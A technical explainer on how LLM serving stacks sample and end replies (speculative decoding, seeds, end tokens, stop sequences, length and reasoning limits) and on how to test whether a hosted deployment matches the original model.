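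The acceptance rule is what preserves the distribution. Let p(x) be the main model's probability for a token, after temperature and any filters, and q(x) the draft model's. The server accepts a proposed token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to p(x) − q(x). In the lunch example at temperature 1, with invented probabilities for the draft model, the rule works out as follows:

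| Token | Main model, p | Draft model, q | Proposed and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " soup" | 0.644 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.644 |
| " rice" | 0.237 | 0.400 | 0.237 | 0 | 0.237 |
| " eggs" | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| " cake" | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.032 |

The draft model proposes " rice" too often, so the server accepts it only 59 per cent of the time. The rejections give the other three tokens exactly the probability they were missing, so the totals match the main model's own probabilities. A poor draft model therefore slows generation but does not reduce quality. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) explains that a simpler rule applies at temperature 0, where the server accepts the proposed token if it is the main model's top choice and otherwise uses the top choice.

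Here the server accepts a proposal 83.7 per cent of the time. If that rate, α, held at every position, a round with K proposed tokens would produce on average

(1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens, or about 3.6 for K = 4. Real acceptance rates fall at later positions, so the true yield is lower.

Speculative decoding's guarantee covers the probabilities of replies, not their exact text. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* warns that replies with and without the method can differ because of rounding and batch size. The guarantee also assumes that the software is correct. When a server handles several requests together, each may accept a different number of tokens, so the sequences advance by different amounts. *Batch speculative decoding Done right* (2025) found that some fast implementations handled this wrongly and produced corrupted text.

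### Shortcuts that change the distribution

Some methods gain speed by accepting tokens that the exact rule would reject. *DIVERSED* (2026) cites a theorem that fewer rejections necessarily mean a larger departure from the main model's distribution.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) analyses one relaxed rule, which accepts a token with probability min(1, p(x) / (ℓ × q(x))), where ℓ is between 0 and 1. With ℓ at 0.5, the server in the lunch example would accept every proposal, so the reply would follow the draft model's probabilities and " rice" would appear 40 per cent of the time instead of 24. The user would still have asked for temperature 1 and would see nothing wrong in the request or the response.

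Another kind of rule accepts any proposed token that a filter such as min-p would keep. The draft model's probabilities then determine how often each permitted token appears. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* compared one such rule, typical acceptance, with exact decoding under the same filter, using Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 69.8 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 36.7 to 27.9 per cent on a multilingual exam. With a similar rule, SpecCascade, the loss was only 0.38 points on school maths but 6.67 on AIME, so the loss may barely show on an easy benchmark. The study found little loss from the rule with ℓ, because that rule still limits how much the draft model can overweight a token.

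In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether such rules save time. They tested 360 combinations of five rules, six benchmarks and twelve pairs of main and draft models. At their loosest settings, the rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average, but the replies were 1.54 times as long. A few extreme cases raised the average length, and the median reply grew by only 8 per cent. Accuracy still fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with graded answers. In one of the worst, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's score on programming problems dropped from 58 to 2 per cent. The rule that stayed closest to the main model lost only half a point of accuracy on average.

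vLLM offers no relaxed rule, so Wang and colleagues had to modify its code to test them. Other programs may take shortcuts by default. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, describes one from the documentation of DwarfStar, a program for running models locally, without having tested it. In its ordinary fast mode, DwarfStar commits a run of drafted tokens whenever they match the greedy choice, even if the user has asked for a higher temperature. The text is then more predictable than the setting implies. An option called `--mtp-exact-sampling` restores the requested distribution.

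### What a seed guarantees

With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens. At temperature 0 it draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) sets a seed anyway, so that anyone who later raises the temperature still gets a seeded run.

Fixing the seed does not prevent rounding differences. In the lunch example, " soup" covers the line from 0 to 0.644. If the random number is 0.6441 and a different batch size moves the boundary to 0.6442, the reply begins with " soup" instead of " rice". This is rare for any one token, but it is more likely to happen somewhere in a long reply than in a short one.

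Combining a seed with batch-invariant kernels removes this variation. vLLM gives an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, and guarantees the same output whatever the size or order of the batch. The guarantee covers only one set-up, because another program may turn the same seed into different random numbers or apply its filters in a different order. Turning on speculative decoding can also change a seeded reply, even with the exact acceptance rule, because the server uses some of the random numbers to accept or reject proposals.

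Users of hosted models may not be able to set a seed. *A minimal probe of task modeling* lists 25 models that accept no seed, besides the 33 without a temperature control. *ToolFailBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, and it treated its Claude runs as deterministic because the temperature was 0. Tamba's results make that assumption doubtful.

Repeating a perfectly reproducible run with the same seed gives the same output, so the repeats count as only one sample of what the model might say. A developer should keep the seed to reproduce a fault and vary it to measure how often the fault occurs.

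## Deciding where the answer ends: end tokens, stop sequences and length limits

A language model can always supply probabilities for one more token, so the serving stack checks after every token whether to end the reply. A reply normally ends when the model has generated an end token, the text contains a stop sequence chosen by the caller, or the reply has reached a length limit.

### What the application receives

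The finish reason records which of these happened, though some APIs give more detail than others. The table compares the values in OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions format with those in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*.

| How the reply ended | What the user sees | OpenAI's format | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token | The whole answer | `stop` | `end_turn` |
| Stop sequence | The text before the match, which may or may not be a whole answer | `stop` | `stop_sequence` |
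| Limit | Text that breaks off, often in mid-sentence, or no text at all | `length` | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` |

OpenAI's format uses the same value for end tokens and stop sequences, so an answer that a stop sequence cut short looks finished. vLLM adds a separate field, `stop_reason`, to distinguish them. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?*, the field contains the stop string or token ID that ended the answer.

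Anthropic's API has a few more values. One marks a tool call and another a refusal by its safety classifiers. A third marks a pause after a long series of web searches or similar steps, and the application is supposed to resume the response. All of these arrive as successful responses, so software that checks only for errors will treat an incomplete answer as complete.

### How a model learns to end its turn

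In training, an end token follows each complete text, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. After "2 + 2 = 4.", for example, the end token is the most probable next token.

Fine-tuning can undo this by accident. Training software processes several examples at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens until all have the same length. It then excludes the padding from training, usually by marking those positions with −100. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, describes what happens when the padding token and the end token share an ID. Suppose an example consists of token 42, the end token 2 and two padding tokens:

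| Padding token | Sequence | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the same as the end token | 42, 2, 2, 2 | 42, −100, −100, −100 |
| 0, a token of its own | 42, 2, 0, 0 | 42, 2, −100, −100 |

In the first row, the software has excluded the real ending along with the padding. A model trained this way isn't trained to stop and may write until it reaches the limit. Phi-3 and Phi-4 both used the same ID for padding and the end token. Software that tracks which positions it padded avoids the problem because it doesn't use the ID to identify padding.

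Chat models often have two end tokens. In the first stage of training, developers use an end-of-text token to separate unrelated documents. When they later train the model on conversations, they put an end-of-turn token after each message. In *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*, a forum discussion of Llama 3.1, users suggest that Meta chose a new token to avoid overwriting what the model had learned about the old one. That is a guess, but a sensible one, because anything may follow the end of a text, while the end of a turn is followed by the other person's message.

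The most common symptom of a wrong end token is that the model writes a made-up next message from the user and then answers it. This happens because the server doesn't stop at the end of the turn, so the model continues with what came next in training.

A model can also end its turn too soon. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply of two or three tokens with the stop reason `end_turn`, most often after a tool result. Anthropic traces many of these replies to applications that add text after every tool result. Claude follows this pattern and ends its turn where user text usually follows. Sending the tool result alone prevents this. Sending the empty reply back unchanged doesn't help, but a new user message such as "Please continue" can.

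### Which file names the end tokens

Three files that ship with a model can each name an end token, and they don't always agree. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, part of the documentation for a set of model-building tools, sets out which of them the Transformers library uses when it generates text:

| Source | Does it decide when generation stops? |
|---|---|
| `tokenizer_config.json` | No. The tokenizer and the chat template use it |
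| `config.json` | Only if the model has no generation config |
| `generation_config.json` | Yes |
| A value passed with the call | Yes, and it replaces the value from the file |

The files overlap because the Transformers library once read the end token from the model config, and later versions moved it to the generation config but kept the older fields. Someone who edits one file by hand can easily leave the others out of date.

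After each step, Transformers checks whether the newest token ID is in the list of end tokens. If the list is missing, only a limit or a stop sequence can end the reply.

vLLM combines the sources instead of choosing one. vLLM's code takes the tokenizer's own end token, adds any others from the generation config, and then adds the token IDs that the caller lists as stop tokens. The same model files can therefore stop properly in vLLM and run on in Transformers, if only the tokenizer config has the right token. A caller who passes a single end token also gets different results, because in Transformers it replaces the defaults and in vLLM it joins them.

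To diagnose a model that won't stop, a developer can load it in Transformers and print `model.generation_config.eos_token_id`. Forgather's guide says the most common mistake occurs when someone adds a chat format to a base model. The tokenizer's end token is then the new end-of-turn token, but the generation config still has only the old end-of-text token. Listing both tokens in the generation config fixes this. The edit is safe and requires no retraining because it affects only when generation stops.

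If the list of end tokens is correct and the model still generates text past the end of its answer, the calling code may be overriding the list. The chat template may also be the cause, because fine-tuning on conversations without an end-of-turn token doesn't teach the model to generate one.

### Llama 3 and Phi-3

Llama 3 made this problem widely known in 2024. Its chat template ended each message with the end-of-turn token, 128009, and the model did the same. But its generation config listed only the end-of-text token, 128001, as a stopping point. "So the model keeps writing," abhi-db explained in *Update generation_config.json*. Other users reported that it wrote new messages for the user, or complained that it "will not shut up".

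Meta's model card told developers to pass both tokens with every call, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* did the same in its example code. But many people used programs that relied on the file. The user omarkilani, who signed the request as Groq, a company that hosts models, asked for the same correction to the 70-billion-parameter version. Meta accepted the changes, and the list for Llama 3 models now has three entries, including 128008, which marks the end of a message.

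Some users still had the problem after Meta declared it fixed, and one solved it by switching to a tokenizer from another copy of the model. People who had already converted the model for llama.cpp needed a new conversion.

Phi-3 had a similar mismatch between its files. The tokenizer config set the end token to 32000, which marks the end of a text, but the chat model ended its turns with 32007. When a user proposed a correction in *Update tokenizer_config.json*, Microsoft closed the request and told people to use the generation config, which already listed several end tokens. One user objected that it was wrong to list a token the chat model would never generate.

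### Phi-4, corrected twice

A later Microsoft model, Phi-4, weakened that objection. Its tokenizer set the end token to 100257, which marks the end of a text, although Microsoft had fine-tuned the model to end its turns with 100265. According to Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025), the model finished its answer with the end-of-turn token, but the software didn't stop there, so the model generated the end-of-text token too. Users saw one or both markers after an otherwise good answer, as Willison did. The generation config at the time listed both tokens, so the fault probably affected programs that took the end token from the tokenizer.

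Unsloth proposed naming token 100265 instead. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a user asked whether the change could disrupt how the model ends its text. A Microsoft employee replied that it could, because the model had been trained on the end-of-text token before fine-tuning, which used the end-of-turn token. After testing the change, Microsoft merged it. The change also cut the generation config's list of end tokens from two to one.

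The problem did appear, and someone later asked Microsoft, on its page for the model, to restore the second token because some answers ran on. Phi-4 ends many of its short replies with the end-of-text token. After "The capital of France is Paris." it gives that token a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn token 0.27. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely token, which here is end-of-text, and that token no longer stops generation. The model then opens a new user turn and writes unrelated text until it reaches the length limit. The software hides the markers around the new turn, so the only visible sign of its opening is a stray "user" after the answer.

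The requester got the same output from old and new versions of Transformers and vLLM, which rules out a bug in one program. The answers stopped cleanly when both tokens were in the list.

Temperature affects how often this fault appears. For this answer, the model would pick the unlisted token 72 per cent of the time at temperature 1, about 88 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0. A developer who lowered the temperature to make the model more reliable would make it run past the end of its answer more often.

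It is safer to list both tokens, because a missing entry can spoil most short answers, while an unnecessary one does almost no harm if the model never generates that token.

### A seed that removed the end token

A request can remove even a correct default. vLLM-Omni extends vLLM to models that produce speech and other media, which also need a token to end their output. According to issue 6177 in the project's GitHub repository, setting a seed could remove that token. Foma summarised the issue and its correction on 22 August 2026.

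A server kept default settings for each stage of a speech model, including its stop token. When a caller supplied sampling settings that contained only a seed of 1234, the server replaced all the defaults with the caller's settings. This removed the stop token and a setting that kept the server from trying to decode the sound tokens as text. A speech model called Gepard then ran to its limit of 1,000 tokens and produced about 46 seconds of noise where the caller expected about 2 seconds of speech.

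At that rate, the speech would have taken around 45 tokens, and the model generated the rest after the speech was complete. A developer would have no reason to expect a seed to affect length, so they would probably have looked for the cause in the speech model.

The correction, number 6182, keeps the caller's seed and length limit but always applies the stage's own stop token. This creates a smaller problem, because if a caller names a different stop token, the server overrides it without a warning. Foma would prefer an error message, because otherwise the request appears to have succeeded as written.

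### Ignoring the end token and setting a minimum length

Callers sometimes switch off the end token, for example in speed tests, so that every reply has the same length. llama.cpp bans the token, so the model has to extend its current answer. With `ignore_eos`, vLLM lets the model generate the token and then continues, so the rest of the output is whatever the model writes after a finished text. vLLM still stops at any token IDs that the caller has listed explicitly. Neither kind of run is suitable for judging a model's quality.

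A minimum length is a temporary ban. In vLLM, `min_tokens` prevents the model from generating any end token until the reply has reached the given number of tokens. If the end tokens together have probability p_end, the ban multiplies the probability of every other token by

1 / (1 − p_end)

In the Phi-4 example, the two end tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, so blocking them makes every other token 100 times as likely. Those tokens shared only 1 per cent because none was a good continuation, but the model now has to pick one. A short factual answer is then followed by padding, repetition or an invented question. Asking for a longer answer in the prompt works better, because the model can fit the whole answer to that length.

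The minimum also applies to stop sequences. vLLM doesn't look for them in the first `min_tokens` tokens, so one that falls entirely within those tokens never ends the reply.

Setting a minimum length once crashed some speech models in vLLM. According to vLLM's documentation, the server always added the text tokenizer's end token to the list of tokens to ban. For Qwen3-TTS that token had ID 151645, but the part of the model that generates sound has only 3,072 possible tokens, so the server tried to ban a token that didn't exist there. The server now removes such IDs from the list before applying the ban.

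### How a stop sequence works

An end token is a single ID, but a stop sequence is text that can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, the model may generate `</answer>` as "</", "answer" and ">". A token can also contain more than the stop sequence. If the stop sequence is a blank line, one token may contain both a full stop and the blank line. The software therefore searches the decoded text for the stop sequence.

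vLLM does this in four steps:

1. Turn the new token into text and add it to the reply.
2. Search the new characters, together with the last L − 1 characters before them, where L is the length of the stop sequence. A match that began in an earlier token has to start within those characters.
3. If there is a match, end the reply and cut the text at the start of the match. With the option `include_stop_str_in_output`, cut it at the end of the match instead.
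4. If there is no match, continue with the next token.

Streaming, in which the user sees the reply as the model writes it, adds a complication. Once the user has seen "</", the server can't take it back. vLLM therefore holds back the last L − 1 characters until the reply is finished. With several stop sequences, it uses the length of the longest. The stop sequence `</answer>` has nine characters, so vLLM holds back eight:

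| New token | Text so far | Text the user has received |
|---|---|---|
| "It" | It | |
| " is" | It is | |
| " 42" | It is 42 | |
| "." | It is 42. | I |
| "</" | It is 42.</ | It |
| "answer" | It is 42.</answer | It is 42. |
| ">" | Match, so the reply ends | It is 42. |

A program that streams text without holding any back would show the user the beginning of the stop sequence. Holding text back keeps the whole sequence hidden but adds a slight delay, which grows with the length of the sequence.

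Dropping the matched text is usually right for a tag like this one, but not when the text is part of the answer. For example, a caller who stops at a closing brace to get a single JSON object receives invalid JSON, because the brace is missing.

vLLM tries the stop sequences in the order the caller lists them, not the order in which they occur in the text. If speculative decoding delivers several tokens at once and two different matches arrive together, the reply may end at the later one and include the earlier.

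A stop sequence can also fail to match. Some Llama 3 users tried to fix the missing end token by adding the text of the end-of-turn marker as a stop sequence. In one popular chat program, this worked only after they unticked "Skip special tokens". With that option on, the program removed the marker when it decoded the tokens, before it searched the text for stop sequences. Giving the token's ID is a more reliable way to stop at a special token.

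### Stop sequences that cut good answers

The software can't tell whether a match marks the end of the answer. A blank line is a common stop sequence in prompts for base models, where the prompt contains several questions and answers separated by blank lines, and the model would otherwise go on to invent another question. Suppose a developer copies that setting into a chat application and a user asks how to descale a kettle. The model writes:

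> Descaling a kettle takes about half an hour and needs only white vinegar and water. Here is how to do it:
>
> 1. Half fill the kettle with equal parts of vinegar and water.
> 2. Bring it to the boil and leave it to stand.
> 3. Empty it and rinse it twice.

If the stop sequence is a blank line, a reply that puts one between "Here is how to do it:" and the steps ends there, and the user receives the opening paragraph but none of the steps. In OpenAI's format, the finish reason is `stop`, as it would be for the full answer. One-paragraph answers come through intact, so a quick test with simple questions would pass. If the model begins its reply with a blank line, the user receives nothing.

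Code causes similar accidents. Anthropic's guide illustrates stop sequences with the words "END" and "STOP". Suppose a developer uses "END" in vLLM, tells the model to finish with that word, and a user asks for a database query:

```
SELECT name,
       CASE WHEN age < 18 THEN 'child' ELSE 'adult' END AS age_group
FROM people;
```

The SQL query uses END to close a CASE expression, so the stop sequence "END" cuts the reply off after 'adult', and the database rejects the incomplete query. vLLM matches stop sequences as plain, case-sensitive text, so "END" also matches inside "SEND" and "VENDOR", but not "end".

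With a reasoning model, a stop sequence can end the reply before the model writes the query. vLLM searches all of the model's output for stop sequences before a later step separates the reasoning from the answer. If the stop sequence is "END" and the model repeats its instructions while reasoning, as in "I have to finish with END", the reply stops there. A blank line used as a stop sequence also ends the reply too early, after the first paragraph of reasoning.

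Most current chat models don't need a stop sequence because they have an end token. If an application needs one, the safest choice is a string that would never occur in an answer, and a tester should look for replies that the stop sequence ended earlier than expected. An application can also let the model finish and cut the text afterwards. This uses more tokens, but the full reply is still available if the cut was wrong.

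### Length limits count tokens

The room for a reply depends on two limits:

maximum reply = min(length limit, context length − prompt length)

The context length is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, so a long conversation leaves less room for the answer. Other settings also set limits in tokens, but they count different things. vLLM's `max_tokens` counts only the reply, while `max_length` in Transformers also counts the prompt, so a given `max_length` allows a shorter reply when the prompt is longer. In vLLM's Python interface, `max_tokens` defaults to 16, which is about a dozen English words, so a developer who forgets to set it gets a reply that stops mid-sentence.

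A length limit cuts off the text at whatever point the model has reached. This is easy to notice in prose, but it can be harmful in a tool call because the arguments may be incomplete. Anthropic tells developers to repeat a truncated tool call request with a higher limit. For ordinary text, it suggests either adding a notice that the answer is incomplete or asking the model to continue.

Since the limit counts tokens, a new tokenizer changes how much text fits. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it changed the tokenizer. The same text now took between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens, according to Anthropic. AI Beat (2026) reports outside measurements that went slightly higher. If a text needs r times as many tokens as before, the share that no longer fits under the old limit is

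1 − 1/r

| Text | Tokens compared with Opus 4.6 | Share lost from a reply that just fitted before |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | 1.20 times | 17% |
| Anthropic's upper figure | 1.35 times | 26% |
| Code | 1.29 to 1.45 times | 22 to 31% |
| Technical documentation | 1.47 times | 32% |

Chinese, Japanese and Korean text hardly changed. The measurements are of input text, but they should be a fair guide to the model's replies because it writes with the same tokenizer.

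If the same text takes 1.35 times as many tokens, an unchanged limit cuts off about the last quarter of a reply that used to fill it. Replies that used less than 74 per cent of the old limit still fit, so the fault is easy to miss. Anthropic also warned that the model thinks more at higher effort settings, which uses more tokens. But the model's total token use fell in Anthropic's own coding tests, so some replies may need less room than before. Anthropic advised developers to measure the difference on their own traffic and to allow more headroom in their limits.

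A length limit also eventually ends a repetition loop. vLLM can now end one earlier if the caller turns on repetition detection. The caller sets the longest pattern to look for and the number of repeats that counts as a loop. With a maximum pattern of four tokens and three repeats, generation would stop after "abcdabcdabcd" if each letter were one token. Such a setting could also cut off a table or list that legitimately repeats.

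### When reasoning uses up the limit

Reasoning models write their reasoning before the answer, and both usually count towards the same limit. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and the reasoning takes 3,900, the answer can use only the remaining 196. If the reasoning takes all 4,096, the model stops before it starts the answer, and the user sees nothing.

OpenAI says its models may use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. If a response reaches its token limit, it has the status `incomplete` and may contain no visible text, but the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting that number to suit the application's prompts. Limits carried over from older chat models are often far lower than 25,000.

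*Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* describes how a developer ran into this problem while moving an application to a newer OpenAI interface. Simple prompts worked, but a prompt that needed complex reasoning produced no text. Each failed response had used exactly 2,048 tokens, which turned out to be a default limit. When every failed reply has the same round token count, the cause is nearly always a length limit.

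Raising the length limit does not always fix an unfinished answer. Willison (2026) asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At their highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 returned no picture. Sonnet and Fable each used 128,000 tokens on thinking, which cost $1.28 for Sonnet. One effort level lower, Sonnet produced a good drawing in 41 seconds for less than 6 cents. Anthropic gives 128,000 tokens as the maximum output of the earlier Claude Opus 5, so these runs had probably reached the models' maximum too, leaving a lower effort setting as the only fix.

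Some servers can limit the reasoning separately. vLLM's `thinking_token_budget` ends the reasoning after a given number of tokens, leaving the rest of the limit for the answer. The answer may be worse if the model hadn't finished reasoning, but the application at least receives one.

The reasoning budget only takes effect if it is sent in a field that the server reads. A user on vLLM's forum was extracting data from scanned pages with Qwen3.5-9B, and on dense pages the model reasoned until the limit and never wrote the JSON. The Python interface in version 0.18.0 had no dedicated field for the budget, so the user put it in a field for extra arguments. vLLM accepted the request but ignored the budget, because none of its built-in sampling code reads that field. Later versions have a field for the budget. A quick test is to set a very small budget and check that the reasoning becomes shorter.

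## Testing whether a deployment behaves like the original model

Many of the faults described so far produce no error message, so finding them requires comparing the deployment with a reference. This is usually the published weights on a server set up as the model's maker recommends, or the maker's own service. The quickest tests should come first, because they can catch a wrong template or an ignored setting that would distort a long benchmark.

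### Token IDs and token counts

An operator can start by comparing the server's token IDs with those from the model's original files for a few fixed conversations. These should include a system message, several turns, a tool call with its result, indented code and non-English text. If the IDs match, the model is receiving the right input for those conversations. The comparison doesn't test how the server picks tokens or ends a reply.

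Customers of a hosted service usually can't see the token IDs, but they can see how many input tokens the service counts. *AgentProv* (2026) compared this number with the official template's count for 75 endpoints (each one host's version of one model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Parikh (2026) reports in *Forty Questions* that 44 per cent of these endpoints departed from the official template and that some hosts had added a hidden system prompt.

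Sending messages of different lengths helps to find the cause of surplus tokens. A surplus that stays the same suggests a fixed piece of added text, while one that varies with the wording suggests a different tokenizer. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick billed Parikh for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, while other hosts of that model billed 15, 40 and 21. The higher counts exactly matched those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the endpoint's replies twice gave the model's name as Gemma 4. The host said it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts.

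A matching token count is weaker evidence than matching token IDs, because replacing a correct token with a wrong one doesn't change the total. Services may also add text without billing for it. Several GPT-5 models gave Parikh the correct date, although the bill covered only the 11 tokens of the question.

### Does the service obey its settings?

Extreme values make an ignored setting easy to spot. A limit of ten tokens should cut a long answer short with the finish reason `length`, and a higher reasoning effort should produce more reasoning tokens on hard questions.

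Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested temperature in *API-TAIL* by sending 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and comparing the first 16 tokens of the replies. Six of the 36 endpoints they probed ignored the setting. A tester could run a similar probe by sending each prompt twice at each temperature. In an invented example, the two replies match for 18 of 20 prompts at temperature 0 but for only 6 at temperature 1. If the endpoint ignored temperature, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tests.

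This probe shows that the setting has some effect, but a server that applied 0.7 when the request asked for 1 would still pass. Checking the value itself requires the longer method of counting first tokens over many replies.

### Comparing token probabilities

Even with greedy decoding, ordinary rounding differences can make an honest host fail a test that requires its replies to match the reference model's exactly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this test with 100 prompts and two small models, and the services' replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

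Log probabilities are more useful than the reply text alone because they show how large the difference is. The tester compares them token by token and stops where the two replies first diverge, since later probabilities depend on different preceding text. Running the reference on two kinds of GPU, or at two batch sizes, shows roughly how much variation is normal. A consistently larger gap between the deployment and the reference suggests different weights or a different prompt.

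Cai and colleagues consider comparing log probabilities the strongest test that relies on software alone, and sensitive enough to detect quantization. But they also found differences between versions of the same software, and concluded that the method isn't accurate enough to establish whether a deployment matches the original model. The test also requires the service to return log probabilities. Of the 11 services they listed in March 2025, four returned none and two returned only one per token. Comparing raw log probabilities can't detect a wrong temperature or filter either, because the server applies those settings afterwards.

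### Comparing samples of whole answers

If a service returns only text, a tester can collect many answers from it and from the reference, and ask whether the same distribution could have produced both sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. If x and x′ are two reference answers to a prompt, and y and y′ two of the service's answers, the distance between the distributions is

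D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose that, in the lunch example, answers are one token long, the reference uses temperature 1 and the service wrongly uses 0.5. Two reference answers match with probability 0.479, two service answers match with probability 0.762, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.586. D is therefore 0.479 + 0.762 − 2 × 0.586 = 0.069. If the service also used temperature 1, D would be 0.

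Even when a deployment matches the original model, D estimated from a small sample usually isn't exactly 0, so the tester needs to know how large it can get by chance. One way to find out is to mix all the answers, split them at random into two sets and recalculate D, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the difference is treated as statistically significant.

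In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. One host's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Distance from the original explained about 39 per cent of the variation in differences in coding accuracy, so it was only a moderate guide to quality.

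Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the test, which detected 8-bit quantization less than 20 per cent of the time on smaller models. On larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version.

The test also reports any difference, harmless or not. A host that adds a short system prompt to the right model can fail, and in *AgentProv*'s experiments, as Parikh summarises them, the test rejected 67 per cent of honest models with such a prompt. Mei and colleagues therefore designed a test that allows for ordinary differences in settings. It needs the weights of the claimed model, which score every reply from the service:

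z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σ_t² is the variance. The software finds the one temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. If a host uses a different temperature, every reply's score shifts, and the fitted temperature corrects for most of the shift. If a host secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, some of those replies stay surprising at any temperature. The alarm threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including penalties and a default system prompt.

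With 200 requests, this test detected a 10 per cent substitution rate at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. On the 26 ordinary endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, with a threshold that allowed for the same configurations, never detected the main substitutes in short replies. But the new test almost never detected one deployment of the previous Qwen release when the replies were long.

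A deployment can pass the test with different settings, so passing doesn't mean users get the original behaviour. A deployer should also check the fitted temperature, which averaged 0.498 on honest Qwen traffic when the requested temperature was 0.5.

Parikh identifies models more cheaply, using one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". With forty answers, Parikh could identify the right model from 94 candidates 92.5 per cent of the time. In an audit of 96 endpoints, which cost $7.20, 92 matched the advertised model. Eighteen of those 92 still gave measurably different answers from other hosts of the same model, in some cases probably because reasoning was on at one host and off at another.

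The same kinds of test can track one service over time by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a way to do this that uses few tokens.

### Task benchmarks and the Kimi Vendor Verifier

Benchmarks are the slowest tests, but they show whether a difference matters for real tasks. A quick test of basic functions can come first. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, Kundel (2025) recommends starting with a script of tool-call requests, which should produce no invalid requests and a pass rate above 90 per cent. Passing doesn't guarantee accuracy, so Kundel then recommends running AIME with 16 attempts per problem and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 8.

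Moonshot AI released the Kimi Vendor Verifier in 2026, alongside its Kimi K2.6 model. Users of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, had often reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to wrong decoding settings. It then made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and check that applications send back earlier reasoning. It later found a stark gap between its service's scores and another host's on a public benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. The company worried that users couldn't tell a weak model from a badly run one.

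The verifier has six checks:

| Check | What it should expose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A service that doesn't enforce the required temperature, top-p and other settings |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | A broken image pipeline, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about varied images) | Errors in how the server prepares images |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Faults that build up over long replies, such as quantization damage or errors in the stored results for earlier tokens |
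| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong moments or with invalid arguments |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | Faults in a complete programming task |

A service has to pass the first check before the others begin. At temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, Moonshot AI's reference scores are 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Outsiders can't repeat the whole run because the SWE-bench check needs a protected environment that the company hasn't released.

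The tool-call check replays stored requests and compares the service's decisions with the official ones. For K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI sets a threshold of 0.73 on the combined measure of wanted and missed calls. Even the company's own services differ slightly, with Turbo making 15 more calls than the standard service in the K2 baseline that vLLM published.

Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognise a public benchmark and answer it with the original model. Deployers can reduce this risk by adding private questions from their own work to the test.

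### gpt-oss-120b on different hosts

In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 through a number of hosts, 32 times each, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores when they first appeared and again on 20 August:

| Host | First result | 20 August |
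|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. An update fixed this. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, and Willison thought the compression probably explained its score. Nobody had explained Amazon's result at the time.

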